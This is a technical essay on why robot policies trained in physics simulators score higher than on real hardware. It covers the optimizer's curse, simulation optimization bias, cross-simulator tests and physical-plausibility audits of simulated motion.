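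Testing in new scenes catches policies that have memorized their training buildings. But the engine handles collisions by the same rules in every building, so the navigation policies that had learned to slide along walls still did well in unfamiliar ones. Testing with new random seeds mainly exposes fragile exploits, while training favors exploits that work nearly every time.

### Choosing the best of 100 policies

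Suppose a team trains 100 policies, runs enough episodes to make luck negligible, and keeps the policy with the highest simulated score. Across the policies, real scores and artifact bonuses are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

According to Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws are 5.015 standard deviations apart on average, which puts the highest about 2.51 above the mean. The simulated scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, so the winner scores about

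2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5.

Real scores and bonuses contribute equally to the spread, so on average each makes up half of the winner's simulator score. The winner scores 3.5 every time it is rerun in the simulator, but about 1.8 on the robot.

If the simulator is instead perfect and the extra variation comes from luck in a short test, the winner still scores 3.5 at first and its true performance is still 1.8. But reruns average 1.8, because the good luck doesn't carry over. Retesting therefore corrects for luck but not for artifacts.

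*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general problem that the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worth less than its estimate. In one of the paper's examples, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

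Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods for adjusting such estimates. For the 100 policies, the right adjustment is to multiply the winner's score by

σ_R² / (σ_R² + σ_A²) = 1/2,

where σ_R and σ_A are the standard deviations of the real scores and the bonuses. But the simulated scores reveal only the total variance, σ_R² + σ_A² = 2. The same 100 numbers could come from a perfect simulator or from one in which every difference between policies is an artifact. To find the right adjustment, the team needs information from outside the simulator.

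The policy that scores highest in simulation is usually not the best one on the robot. The best real score among the 100 averages 2.5, about 0.7 higher than the average real score of the policy chosen in simulation. Gwern explains in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* that the top performer on one measure is rarely the top performer on a related one, and that a match becomes less likely as the group grows. In the navigation tests by Kadian and colleagues, nine pairs of policies ranked in the opposite order on the robot from their order in simulation.

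### Searching harder

The table extends the example to smaller and larger searches.

| Policies searched | Winner's simulated score | Winner's real score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

A larger search increases the overestimate but also finds a better robot policy. This assumes that the bonuses are normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare.

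Suppose instead that one policy in 100 discovers an exploit worth 10 points and the others get no bonus. A search of 10 policies has a 90% chance of containing no exploit, and its winner's real score averages 1.4. A search of 300 policies has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Its winner usually scores around 10 or more in simulation but averages only 0.9 in reality, so searching 30 times as many policies has produced a worse robot. A much larger search would raise the winner's real score again, because it would find many policies with the same exploit and pick the one with the best real score, but it might also find a bigger exploit.

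*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is about language models trained on imperfect rewards, but part of its mathematics applies to any score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. The paper proves how the expected true value of options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises without limit. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are very rare, as in a normal distribution, the expected true value keeps rising, provided that true values have no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, the expected true value returns to the average across all options. This happens because a very high score is then almost always the result of one enormous error, which gives no information about the true value.

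Physics engines may well produce heavy-tailed bonuses. A small error in mass changes a robot's speed by a few percent, but a deep overlap or an unstable joint can throw the robot across the room. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the extreme result. A bounded score can still be misleading, because an exploiting policy and a sound one may both reach 100% success.

The more favorable result, for light-tailed errors, requires real scores and bonuses to be independent, and Kwa and colleagues think they often aren't. In one of their examples, only options whose true value is within one standard deviation of the average have any error. Very strict selection then picks almost entirely from this group, so the winner's expected true value can't be much more than one standard deviation above average, even though the error is light-tailed.

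Robot exploits can work similarly. A robot that vibrates its feet to slide across the floor isn't taking good steps, so a larger bonus comes with a lower real score. If the bonuses have twice the standard deviation of the real scores and a correlation of −0.5 with them, the selected policy performs no better on the robot, on average, than one picked at random.

### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a related kind of optimism that arises in domain randomization because a policy can train on only a limited number of sampled simulations. More simulation can reduce this optimism.

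Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected score of the policy with parameters θ in a simulation with physical parameters ξ. The average over n sampled simulations is

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ).

The simulation optimization bias is the expected excess of the best average found on a sample over the best average truly attainable across the whole distribution of simulations:

b = E[max_θ Ĵₙ(θ)] − max_θ E[J(θ, ξ)].

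This bias is never negative. Let θ* be the policy with the best true average. The winner on any sample scores at least as well on that sample as θ* does, because θ* was also available:

max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ≥ Ĵₙ(θ*).

Averaging both sides over all possible samples turns the left side into the first term of b. The right side becomes the true average of θ*, which is the second term, because a sample average has no bias for a policy fixed in advance. So b ≥ 0. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, such as the maximum, the average of the function's values is at least its value at the average.

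More simulations can reduce the bias and never increase it. A policy's average score over n + 1 simulations equals the average of the n + 1 scores obtained by leaving out one simulation at a time. Choosing one policy for all of these subsets can't give a higher average than choosing the best policy for each subset. The expected best score on n + 1 simulations therefore can't exceed that on n, while the best true average stays the same.

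Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult who doesn't know whether they are on Mars or Venus, with a 70% chance of Venus. The person can set the catapult's spring and wants to fly as low as possible. With the paper's values, the best setting gives an average height of 30 meters. If the person plans using a single randomly drawn planet, some setting gives a height of zero on that planet, so the bias is 30 meters. Used without knowing the planet, that setting would give an average height of 64 meters. Planning with two random draws reduces the bias to 14 meters, and 30 draws reduce it to 0.9 meters.

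### SPOTA's stopping rule

Nobody can compute the bias directly for a real training problem, because that would require the best policy over infinitely many simulations. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate the optimality gap, the difference between the best attainable score and the score of the policy at hand. Their method, SPOTA, uses this estimate to decide when to stop training:

1. Draw a set of simulations and train a candidate policy on it.
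2. Draw 20 more sets and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on that reference's own simulations, with the same starting states and noise, and record how much better the reference does.
4. If a reference does worse than the candidate, substitute a better reference, or count the difference as zero if none does better.
5. Resample the recorded differences 1,000 times to estimate an upper limit on their average with about 95% confidence.
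6. Stop if this limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, repeat with more simulations.

The reference policies have the advantage of training on the simulations used for the comparison. If they still do little better than the candidate, the candidate probably hasn't overfitted to the simulations it was trained on.

Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on a ball-balancer, which tilts a plate to bring a ball to its center, and a cart-pole, which moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The final estimate was 46.42 points for the ball-balancer, against a threshold of 50, and 55.14 for the cart-pole, against a threshold of 60. These were fairly small losses, because each step earned at most 1 point and training episodes lasted up to 2,000 steps on the ball-balancer and 2,500 on the cart-pole.

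They then ran each policy 40 times on the real ball-balancer and 10 times on the real cart-pole, without further training. The SPOTA policies usually worked, as did policies from EPOpt, an earlier method that also uses randomized simulations. Policies trained in a single fixed simulation had solved the task in that simulation, but on the real robots they succeeded in only two ball-balancer trials and no cart-pole trials.

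This is good evidence for randomized training, but weaker evidence for the stopping rule, since EPOpt's policies also transferred without the rule. It doesn't show that the failed policies exploited an artifact, either. Muratore and colleagues suggest that the fixed friction value may explain the failures on the ball-balancer, but they didn't test this.

### Errors that every sample shares

The bias that Muratore and colleagues define comes from overfitting to sampled parameter values. It doesn't include errors that are the same in every sample. To separate the two, write the score in simulation i as

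J(θ, ξᵢ) = R(θ) + A(θ) + Bᵢ(θ),

where Bᵢ is the part of the error that changes with the sampled parameters and averages to zero, and A is the part that stays the same. If Bᵢ has a standard deviation of 0.3 meters per second, averaging over 100 simulations reduces it to 0.03. If an integration error adds 0.5 meters per second in all of them, the average still contains the full 0.5. The simulation optimization bias can therefore be almost zero for a policy that gets most of its speed from an exploit.

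A shared error is a modeling error present in both the training and test simulations. SPOTA can't detect an exploit of such an error, because the candidate and reference policies all run in the same engine. If they all exploit the same contact bug equally, their scores barely differ and SPOTA accepts the candidate. Testing on held-out parameter values has the same limitation. It can show whether a policy depends on particular values of friction or mass, but not whether it depends on the engine's friction law.

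Even very broad randomization of a simulator's parameters leaves many errors in every version. For the ball-balancer, Muratore and colleagues varied gravity, the ball's mass and size, the gear ratio, motor properties, friction, and delays of up to 60 milliseconds, but every simulation used the same equations of motion. All the policies lost more performance between simulation and the real robot on the cart-pole than on the ball-balancer. The researchers suspected effects that their equations left out, such as heavy wear on the cart's plastic drive gear. Aljalbout and colleagues also list wear and tear among the effects that simulations often omit. Nothing suggests that the policies exploited the missing wear, but running more simulations with the same equations could not have revealed it.

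Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their method, SPOTA, assumes the real machine lies within the range of sampled simulations, which nobody can guarantee. Testing in a second simulator can help if it doesn't have the same error as the training simulator.

### Policies that transfer anyway

Many policies that researchers have tested only in simulation work on a robot at the first attempt. Aljalbout and colleagues cite four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain and racing drones that beat human champions after training in simulation. They also argue that a simulator doesn't have to copy reality exactly, because a policy can be robust to the differences. Such successes might seem surprising if tests in the training simulator were so uninformative.

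Successful transfers are less surprising given that a policy can gain much of its simulated score from artifacts and still be good. Of the 100 policies, the one that scored highest in simulation has a real score of 1.8, so it would do better on the robot than about 96% of the group. A team might reasonably call that a successful transfer, even though the simulated score was twice the real one. The limits on what the test can reveal don't imply that most policies fail.

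A policy is most likely to transfer well when the bonuses are small compared with the real differences between policies. The table shows the effect for the best of 100 policies, with the standard deviation of the real scores still at 1.

| Standard deviation of the bonuses | Winner's simulated score | Winner's real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

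In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm a similar effect, that expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Using measured motor limits and realistic contact settings should make large bonuses rarer. Tasks on which sound policies perform much better than poor ones also help, because real differences in performance then mostly determine the ranking.

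A weak search also reduces the overestimate. A policy picked at random from the 100 has an average bonus of zero, because it wasn't selected for its score. A short training run, or one that only adjusts a ready-made gait, has fewer chances to find an exploit, but also fewer chances to find a policy that performs better on the real robot.

Training doesn't reward a policy for exploiting artifacts that don't help with the task. Transfer can still fail for other reasons, as it did with Bullet's built-in motor model, which seems to have slowed the simulated Minitaur.

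Published successes may also give too favorable a picture. Researchers are more likely to publish results from a robot that walks than from one that falls, and developers often adjust the reward after failures on hardware. The final policy may then work on its first real trial only because earlier policies had revealed some of the simulator's errors.

A team can't tell from simulated scores alone how much of a score comes from simulator artifacts. If it has also tested several earlier policies on the robot, it can estimate how much artifacts usually add and discount the next simulated score accordingly. The estimate holds only while the simulator, task and training method stay similar, because a longer search or a new reward can lead to an artifact that none of the earlier policies used.

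## Running the policy in a second simulator

Testing a policy in a second simulator can provide some information that repeated tests in the training simulator can't. A cross-simulator evaluation, which roboticists often call a sim-to-sim test, runs the policy without retraining in a simulator it has never trained in. A policy that got its speed from a contact bug in one engine should slow down in an engine without that bug. The test can't damage a robot, but it takes care to set up, and its results are easy to misread.

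### Moving the policy across

The aim is to change the engine and keep everything else the same.

1. Load the same robot. Many simulators read the same file formats, which list a robot's links, joints and masses. Isaac Gym, Nvidia's simulator for training thousands of robots in parallel, imports both the common URDF format and MuJoCo's MJCF, as *RL from Physical Feedback* (2025) notes.
2. Compare the loaded models. Masses, inertias and joint limits should agree, but an importer may merge links or fill gaps with default values.
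3. Match the joint controllers, including gains, torque limits, delays and update rates. Gu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Humanoid-Gym*, use a policy that issues 100 commands per second and a joint controller that updates 1,000 times per second. A second simulator has to keep both rates.
4. Match friction, contact stiffness, damping and the time step as closely as the two engines allow.
5. Translate the policy's inputs and outputs. Engines may list joints in different orders or measure angles in different units. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, wrote a software layer that makes these conversions, rescales commands to each engine's range, and records the mismatches that remain.
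6. Play simple open-loop motions, which follow a fixed series of commands with no policy to correct them. With the robot hanging in the air, each joint can follow a sine wave in both simulators. At two swings per second, a 10-millisecond difference in delay appears as a lag of about 7 degrees. A block on a tilting slope tests friction.
7. Freeze the policy, along with the constants that scale its inputs, and run it many times in both simulators from the same starting states.
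8. Compare the motions as well as the scores, including joint angles, the timing of footfalls, motor power, and how the robot fails. Small differences grow with every contact, so two runs may soon diverge even if the port is sound. Averages over many runs are more informative.

### Reading a drop in score

A large drop in performance means that the policy depends on something that differs between the two simulators. That could be an artifact in the first, but the second might model the floor less realistically. A sound gait might also be so finely tuned to one contact stiffness that the robot falls at another, or someone may have made a mistake in the port.

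Porting mistakes tend to make every policy fail early. If the left knee receives the right knee's commands, for example, the robot collapses almost at once. Dependence on the first simulator's contact physics usually appears only once the feet touch the floor, and it affects some policies more than others.

A few checks help separate these causes. Given observations recorded in the first simulator, the ported policy should produce the same commands as the original, so any difference points to a software error. A controller that works on the real robot should also work in the second simulator. If it doesn't, the port or the second engine is suspect. Researchers can also train a new policy in the second simulator with the same method to find out whether the task is possible there.

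If the dependence is real, researchers can look for its source by changing the training engine one feature at a time to resemble the second engine, and rerunning the same policy after each change. For instance, they can replace a square friction limit with a round one. If the score collapses after a change, the policy relied on the feature that was changed. Only a measurement on a real surface or motor can establish which engine models that feature correctly.

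### Humanoids in an unfamiliar engine

Lei and colleagues provide the most detailed numbers. They trained humanoid policies to imitate 14 recorded motions in Isaac Gym, Genesis, and Isaac Sim, a newer Nvidia simulator, and reserved MuJoCo for testing. A run failed if the average position error of the robot's body parts exceeded half a meter at any point. The table gives success rates in percent for runs without randomized physical parameters.

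| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100 | 32.1 | 22.9 | 50.0 |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3 | 95.7 | 60.0 | 3.6 |
| Genesis | 4.3 | 72.1 | 100 | 12.1 |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 |

Every policy did well where it had trained, but most did badly in other simulators. Training in all three simulators at once raised success in MuJoCo to 56.4%. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 52.8%, which is the percentage-point difference from the weakest baseline, Isaac Sim. The gain over training in Isaac Gym alone was 6.4 points. The published rates are consistent with ten runs of each motion. If so, one motion going from ten failures to ten successes could account for the entire 6.4-point gain.

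Policies didn't transfer more reliably between simulators with similar physics. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, yet policies transferred poorly between them. Genesis follows MuJoCo's contact model, but policies trained in Genesis did far better in Isaac Sim than in MuJoCo. If the policies had mainly exploited a bug in PhysX, they should have transferred well between the two PhysX simulators. Differences in settings, motor models or the port itself could explain much of the drop in performance, and Lei and colleagues report no test that separates these causes.

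The policies trained in all three simulators succeeded in 92.9% of runs in Isaac Gym and 100% in Isaac Sim. The motions were therefore possible in both, and the single-engine policies failed there because they had learned behavior too specific to the simulator they trained in. There is no such control for MuJoCo, because none of the policies in the comparison trained in it, so some of the failures in MuJoCo may come from a harder task or an imperfect port.

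For one motion, Lei and colleagues also tested ordinary domain randomization. Policies trained that way in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10% of MuJoCo runs, as did policies trained in both simulators at once. Adding Genesis as a third training simulator raised the rate to 100%. One motion is too few to show that training in several engines generally works better than varying the parameters of one.

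The researchers then ran policies trained in several simulators, this time also with randomized parameters, on a real Unitree G1. They report that all of the policies worked, and they provide videos but no trial counts. They did not test any policy trained in only one simulator on the robot, so we don't know whether the low scores in MuJoCo would have predicted failures on hardware.

### Evolving a gait in four engines

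Boeing (2009), in *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer*, had already used several physics engines to select controllers. He wrote software that runs one robot model in many engines, and tested 13 of them on friction, bouncing, collisions and joints. None did well at everything. He connected this approach to Jakobi's base set, in that a controller should rely only on behavior that independent simulators agree on. This assumes that each simulator is right more often than wrong.

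Boeing first evolved four gaits in a single high-accuracy simulator for Andy, a two-legged robot 35 centimeters tall. Each gait took more than a week of computing on five PCs. Only two worked on the robot, and the better one averaged 4.1 steps before falling. He thought the other two probably relied on behavior found only in the simulator, though he also mentioned worn motors, battery power and flexible joints as problems.

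For the next robot, Andy 2, he scored every gait in four physics engines and added the scores. The Novodex engine consistently gave higher scores than ODE, so he rescaled the scores to stop any engine from dominating. A gait that failed outright in one engine scored zero overall. At one stage of the search, some gaits improved in one engine while getting worse in the others, as would be expected if they were exploiting flaws in that engine.

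Later, scores rose in three engines and fell in the fourth. Boeing considered that the fourth engine might be inaccurate, or that the other three might share an assumption, such as the same method of detecting collisions. Counting how many engines agree can't show which explanation is correct.

He reports that gaits evolved in several engines outperformed those from earlier approaches. Controllers for a wall-following underwater robot also performed better when evolved with several fluid models than with one. *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, a later paper by Boeing and Braunl (2012), presents the differences between simulators as a useful range of variation for producing robust controllers without hardware.

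### A reality gap between two simulations

Ligot and Birattari (2019), in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, used only simulation to reproduce the effects of moving controllers to real robots. They started from an earlier experiment with 20 e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled robots. In simulation, neural-network controllers produced by a method called EvoStick beat controllers that another method, Vanilla, had assembled from ready-made behaviors. On the real robots, the Vanilla controllers did better.

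By trial and error, Ligot and Birattari found a second simulation, which they called a pseudo-reality, that reproduced the reversal. It used the same equations as the original and differed only in noise. The noise setting rose from 0.05 to 0.15 for the wheels and from 0.05 to 0.90 for the light sensors, and the chance of failing to locate a neighboring robot rose from 85% to 90%. Performance dropped even though the second simulation was no more complex than the first. They found similar drops with randomly drawn noise settings, so the effect did not depend on their hand-picked values.

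A second simulation that imitates the reality gap might also predict performance on hardware. To find out, Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, all with results on real e-pucks. They compared predictions from the training simulation, the pseudo-reality, and a simulation with randomly drawn noise. For each controller they computed

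error = ((predicted score − real score) / real score)².

The table gives the square root of the median error, as a percentage of the real score, and the share of 43,520 pairs for which each test picked the better controller.

| Test simulation | Typical error, all controllers | Typical error, neural networks | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulation | 100% | about 510% | 47% |
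| Pseudo-reality | 51% | 100% | 54% |
| Random noise settings | 64% | 126% | 51% |

The second simulation corrected much of the inflation in the neural networks' scores but ranked controllers only slightly better than chance. When two controllers came from different families, such as a neural network and a hand-designed controller, it picked the better one 67% of the time, compared with 51% for the training simulation. Within a family, every test was right only about 45% of the time. A team choosing among several versions of one policy would face this harder comparison.

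Ligot and Birattari also used the pseudo-reality to design new controllers, which they ran on the robots. The EvoStick controllers designed this way lost 86% of their simulated performance, compared with 81% for those designed in the original simulation, so the pseudo-reality was not a better copy of the world. It was useful as a test because the controllers being tested had not adapted to it.

Testing in more than one variant helped. The median prediction from 50 random variants had a typical error of 54%, but using 500 gave no further improvement. All the variants ran in the same simulator with the same physics, so the study can't show how well testing in a different engine predicts success. The researchers had also chosen the pseudo-reality to match earlier results on robots, which may have given it an advantage in this comparison.

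### The MuJoCo check for humanoids

Humanoid researchers now often train policies in an Nvidia simulator and test them in MuJoCo before running them on a robot. Gu and colleagues built this check into Humanoid-Gym. They trained walking policies in Isaac Gym, then ran them in MuJoCo on flat and uneven ground. The simulated robots crossed both, and the policies also worked without further training on two real humanoids, 1.2 and 1.65 meters tall. *H2-COMPACT* (2025) describes the same sequence for a G1 that carries objects together with a person.

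Gu and colleagues first adjusted MuJoCo to match the real robot. The simulated legs then followed sine waves in nearly the same way as the real legs. MuJoCo also matched the robot's knee and ankle motion during five seconds of walking more closely than Isaac Gym. The second-simulator check may be useful partly because of these adjustments. Gu and colleagues recommend it to researchers without a robot, who would have no measurements of their own to base such adjustments on.

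They give no success counts and report no hardware trials of policies that had failed in MuJoCo. Without such trials, nobody can tell how often the check rejects a policy that would have worked. No study of legged robots seems to have counted both these wrong rejections and the policies that pass in a second engine but fail on hardware.

A policy that does well in a second engine can still fail on the real robot. The policy without static joint friction did best in Webots but fell when the real robot walked forward. No engine is a reliable test for every task, either. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) reports that different engines did better on different tasks, even after the researchers had tuned the engines' parameters against real data.

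### Errors that both engines share

Two simulators with different names may share much of their physics. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) points out that Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab, which runs on Isaac Sim, both rely on PhysX, and that the rigid-body physics in Genesis resembles MJX, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors. Even unrelated engines usually treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid. If the real robot's leg bends, a policy that relies on a stiff leg can still pass in all of them.

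Errors in the robot file also carry over to the second simulator. If the file omits half a kilogram of cables, both simulated robots are half a kilogram too light, and the simulators agree perfectly in step 2 of the procedure. Weighing the real robot would reveal the mistake.

Lei and colleagues offer a proof that a mixture of simulators has a smaller reality gap than any one of them, but the proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than every individual simulator. This is plausible if one engine gives 10% too much grip and another gives 10% too little. But if three engines give 10%, 20% and 30% too much, any weighted average gives at least 10% too much, so no mixture is better than the best engine alone.

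Other differences arise because engines describe the same property in different ways. With MuJoCo's default time constant and an impedance of 0.95, the stiffness of a contact depends on the masses of the bodies. For a body lying on the floor, it is about 600,000 newtons per meter if the body weighs 12 kilograms and 2,500 if it weighs 50 grams. An engine with one fixed spring stiffness can match either value but not both. A policy that handles light and heavy objects will therefore encounter different contact stiffness in the second engine, however carefully someone ports the simulation. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, warn for similar reasons that parameters measured for one simulator may not carry over to another.

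### When the second simulator helps to choose

A second simulator is most useful before anyone has used it to make decisions. In the earlier example, the best of 100 policies scored 3.5 in the training simulator but 1.8 on the robot. In a second simulator with equally large but independent errors, that policy would score 1.8 on average, the same as on the robot. If the artifact bonuses in the two simulators had a correlation of 0.5, it would score 2.7 on average.

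If the team instead picks the policy with the best average over two independent simulators, it makes a better choice, and the winner's real score rises to 2.0. But the winner now scores 3.1 in both simulators, because the team has also selected for a policy whose score the second simulator's errors happen to raise, so neither score is an unbiased estimate of the real one any longer.

The same happens more gradually when a team changes the reward, retrains, and repeats until a policy passes in MuJoCo. Sometimes a team trains directly in the second simulator. For the Apollo humanoid, Morgenstein and colleagues first trained a policy in Isaac Lab with idealized motors and no delay, then trained a new policy to reproduce its motion in a MuJoCo model that engineers had checked against the robot. They call MuJoCo the validation simulator, but a policy trained there can exploit its errors too. Independent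 evidence then has to come from the robot or from a simulator that wasn't used for training or selection.

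## Checking simulated motion against physics and hardware limits

A plausibility audit checks recorded motion against conservation of energy and the measured limits of the motors. These constraints apply whichever engine computes the motion, so the audit can expose errors that two simulators share. It needs a log of positions, speeds, joint torques and contact forces at every time step of the engine. If the policy issues 50 commands per second and the time step is 2 milliseconds, a log written only when the policy acts would contain one step in ten and would usually miss a force that lasts a single step.

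Every physics engine produces a little overlap, slip and energy drift. To learn how much is normal, the auditor can first run the same checks on a simulated robot that stands still, or on a controller that already works on hardware.

### Overlap, grip and slip

Penetration depth is the largest overlap between any two bodies during the run:

d_max = max dᵢⱼ(t), over all pairs of bodies i, j and all steps t.

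Engines usually report a depth for each contact they find, but not for pairs of bodies they ignore, such as the legs of the simulated soccer players. The audit should therefore compute overlap separately, from the logged positions and the original shapes. An engine may also give no warning when bodies overlap. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) describes how Google's engine Brax kept simulating as usual with the palm of a robot arm below the ground. The depth check misses an object that passes through a thin panel between two steps, unless the audit also tests the path between successive positions. How much overlap to accept depends on how far the real material would deform.

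For grip, the audit divides the sideways force at each contact by the normal force and compares the result with a friction coefficient measured on the real surface:

|f_T| / f_N ≤ μ.

The diagonal push described earlier produces 85 newtons of grip under a load of 100 newtons, a ratio of 0.85, but the real floor allows only 0.6. Ignoring light contacts would miss the cases where ODE's fixed friction limit gives feet too much grip. The ratio becomes erratic when a foot barely touches the ground, but adding up the sideways and normal forces over a whole footstep before dividing avoids this problem. The check can't reveal a wrong friction coefficient in the simulator if the audit uses the same value.

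Foot slip is the distance that a foot slides while it carries load:

s = Σ |v_T| h, over steps with f_N above a small threshold,

where v_T is the foot's sideways speed and h the time step. A large value is not proof of an exploit, since skating robots slide on purpose. The work done by friction is more informative. A fixed floor can only take energy from a sliding foot, so the sum of f_T · v_T · h over one contact should never be clearly positive. If it is, the simulated floor is pushing the robot along. A policy can still pass this test by sliding over a floor with too little friction.

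Checks on slip need to account for the engine's own errors. SimBenchmark, a comparison of five engines by the developers of RaiSim, one of the five, reports that MuJoCo had a constant slip that needed extra processing in simulations of legged robots. It also reports that the contact models of ODE and DART failed to reproduce slip under some conditions.

### An energy balance

A robot's mechanical energy is

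E = Σ (½mᵢvᵢ² + ½ωᵢᵀIᵢωᵢ + mᵢgzᵢ) + E_spring,

where the sum runs over its parts, v is the speed of a part's center of mass, ω its rotation, I its inertia matrix and z its height. E_spring is the energy stored in springs. The motors supply

W = Σ τⱼ q′ⱼ h,

summed over all joints and steps, with torque τ and joint speed q′. For speed it is best to use the average of the values before and after each step, because the final speed alone overstates the work of an accelerating joint. If nothing else pushes the robot, then

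ΔE − W = energy created by the simulation − energy lost to friction, damping and impacts.

A clearly positive result means that the simulation created energy.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A 12-kilogram robot starts at rest and jumps, raising its center of mass by 0.5 meters. That takes

12 × 9.81 × 0.5 ≈ 59 J.

The log shows that the motors supplied 41 joules, and no spring was loaded at the start, so the other 18 joules came from the simulation. The simulation added more than that if the robot lost energy to friction on the way up or if its legs were still moving at the top. With 41 joules, a real robot could rise by 35 centimeters at most.

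The assumption that no spring was loaded must also hold for the floor. If the simulation starts with the feet slightly sunk into the floor, the soft contact acts as a compressed spring, storing energy that the motors did not supply.

Energy losses can hide energy that the simulator wrongly creates. If the simulation creates 18 joules while damping and impacts remove 25, the balance comes to −7 and looks normal. Logging the losses separately helps, as does checking each flight phase by itself, when the feet lose no energy to the ground. The balance also can't detect impossible motors, because the energy from a motor that delivers four times its real power is still fully accounted for.

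### Momentum and impulse

Outside forces have to explain every change in the robot's overall motion:

m(v₂ − v₁) = Σ (f_contact + mg) h,

where v₁ and v₂ are the velocities of the center of mass at the start and end of a period, f_contact is the total contact force and g is gravity, all as vectors. While the robot is in the air, the contact term is zero. Its center of mass must then follow a parabola, and its angular momentum must stay constant if air resistance is negligible. This version needs no contact forces, so it works even with engines that don't report them. It would catch Sims's creatures that moved by hitting themselves with paddles.

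A robot can pass the momentum check even when the engine throws it out of an overlap, because the engine logs the contact force it applies, and that force accounts for the robot's change in momentum. The energy balance shows the error because the robot gains energy that its motors didn't supply.

Some engines instead move overlapping bodies apart without changing their velocity, which neither side of the momentum equation includes. A third comparison covers that, between the change in a position and the logged speed:

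r = |q_new − q_old − h·q′|.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* applies a similar check to neural-network simulators, which can predict joint angles that don't follow from the joint speeds they predict. The check ranked some groups of simulators well by accuracy, but it wasn't shown to be better than simply measuring prediction error eight steps ahead. It also failed as an alarm during a run.

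### Motor limits and rapid commands

The audit has to check torque and speed at the same instant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a knee motor can produce up to 60 newton-meters and turn at up to 25 radians per second, but can deliver at most 400 watts. A policy that uses 40 newton-meters at 20 radians per second stays within the torque and speed limits but requires 800 watts. The audit should compare each logged pair with the motor's measured torque-speed curve and report how often and how far the policy exceeds it. Kang and colleagues' simulated flip would have failed this test.

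Over longer periods, the total power of all joints should stay within what the battery can deliver, and each motor's root-mean-square torque, √(mean of τ²), should stay below the torque it can hold without overheating. A torque-speed curve measured on a full battery overstates the torque available when the battery voltage sags. None of these checks covers gear play or broken gear teeth.

A policy can also stay within every torque limit but change its commands faster than the motor can follow. For a motor with a simple lag, the response to a command that oscillates f times per second shrinks by the factor

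1 / √(1 + (f/f_b)²),

where f_b is the bandwidth, the frequency at which the response has fallen to 71%. Engineers can measure it by making the real joint follow faster and faster sine waves. A policy that issues 50 commands per second can reverse its command 50 times per second, which is 25 full oscillations. A motor with a bandwidth of 10 would reproduce only 37% of that motion.

The audit computes how much of the command signal's power lies above the bandwidth:

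share = Σ_{f > f_b} |A(f)|² / Σ |A(f)|²,

where A(f) is the strength of the command at frequency f, after subtracting its average. A high share shows that the policy jitters, but not that the jitter helps. Sensor noise can pass through a policy into its commands and do nothing useful. Running the policy again with the commands smoothed to the motor's bandwidth can distinguish the two, although smoothing also delays them, by about 16 milliseconds for a bandwidth of 10. A sound policy may fail from the delay alone.

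### Refining the simulation

The other kind of test reruns the policy in a changed simulation. The simplest change is to halve the time step. Real floors have no time step, so if the height of a jump changes, some of that height comes from the way the simulator calculates motion.

Integration errors often shrink in proportion to the step, which allows an estimate of the score at a step of zero:

J₀ ≈ 2J(h/2) − J(h).

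Suppose a policy jumps 50 centimeters with a time step of 2 milliseconds and 42 centimeters with 1 millisecond. The formula gives an estimate of 34 centimeters, so a third run at half a millisecond should give about 38. If the result is quite different, the errors aren't shrinking regularly and the estimate can't be trusted. Irregular errors are common when feet hit the ground.

A test that reruns a policy at a different physics time step should change only the engine's step. The policy and the joint controllers have to run at their original rates, and step-dependent settings such as ODE's error reduction parameter (ERP) have to be converted so that the floor keeps the same stiffness. A rise in score is as suspicious as a drop, but neither proves an exploit, since a physically valid gait may be tuned to the original step.

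Long runs are hard to compare because small differences grow over time. In their 2015 comparison of physics engines, *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov avoided this problem by first running each engine with a step of 1/64 of a millisecond. They then restarted the engine from points along that reference run with larger steps, and measured how far it diverged from the reference over short stretches.

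They also used a fixed controller to make a simulated hand hold an object while the arm swung. The largest time step at which the hand kept hold of the object was 1/32 ms in Bullet, 1/4 ms in ODE, 2 ms in PhysX and 16 ms in MuJoCo, which the three researchers had developed. With small enough steps, the hand held on in every engine. Coarse steps made this task harder, so a coarse time step doesn't always favor the robot.

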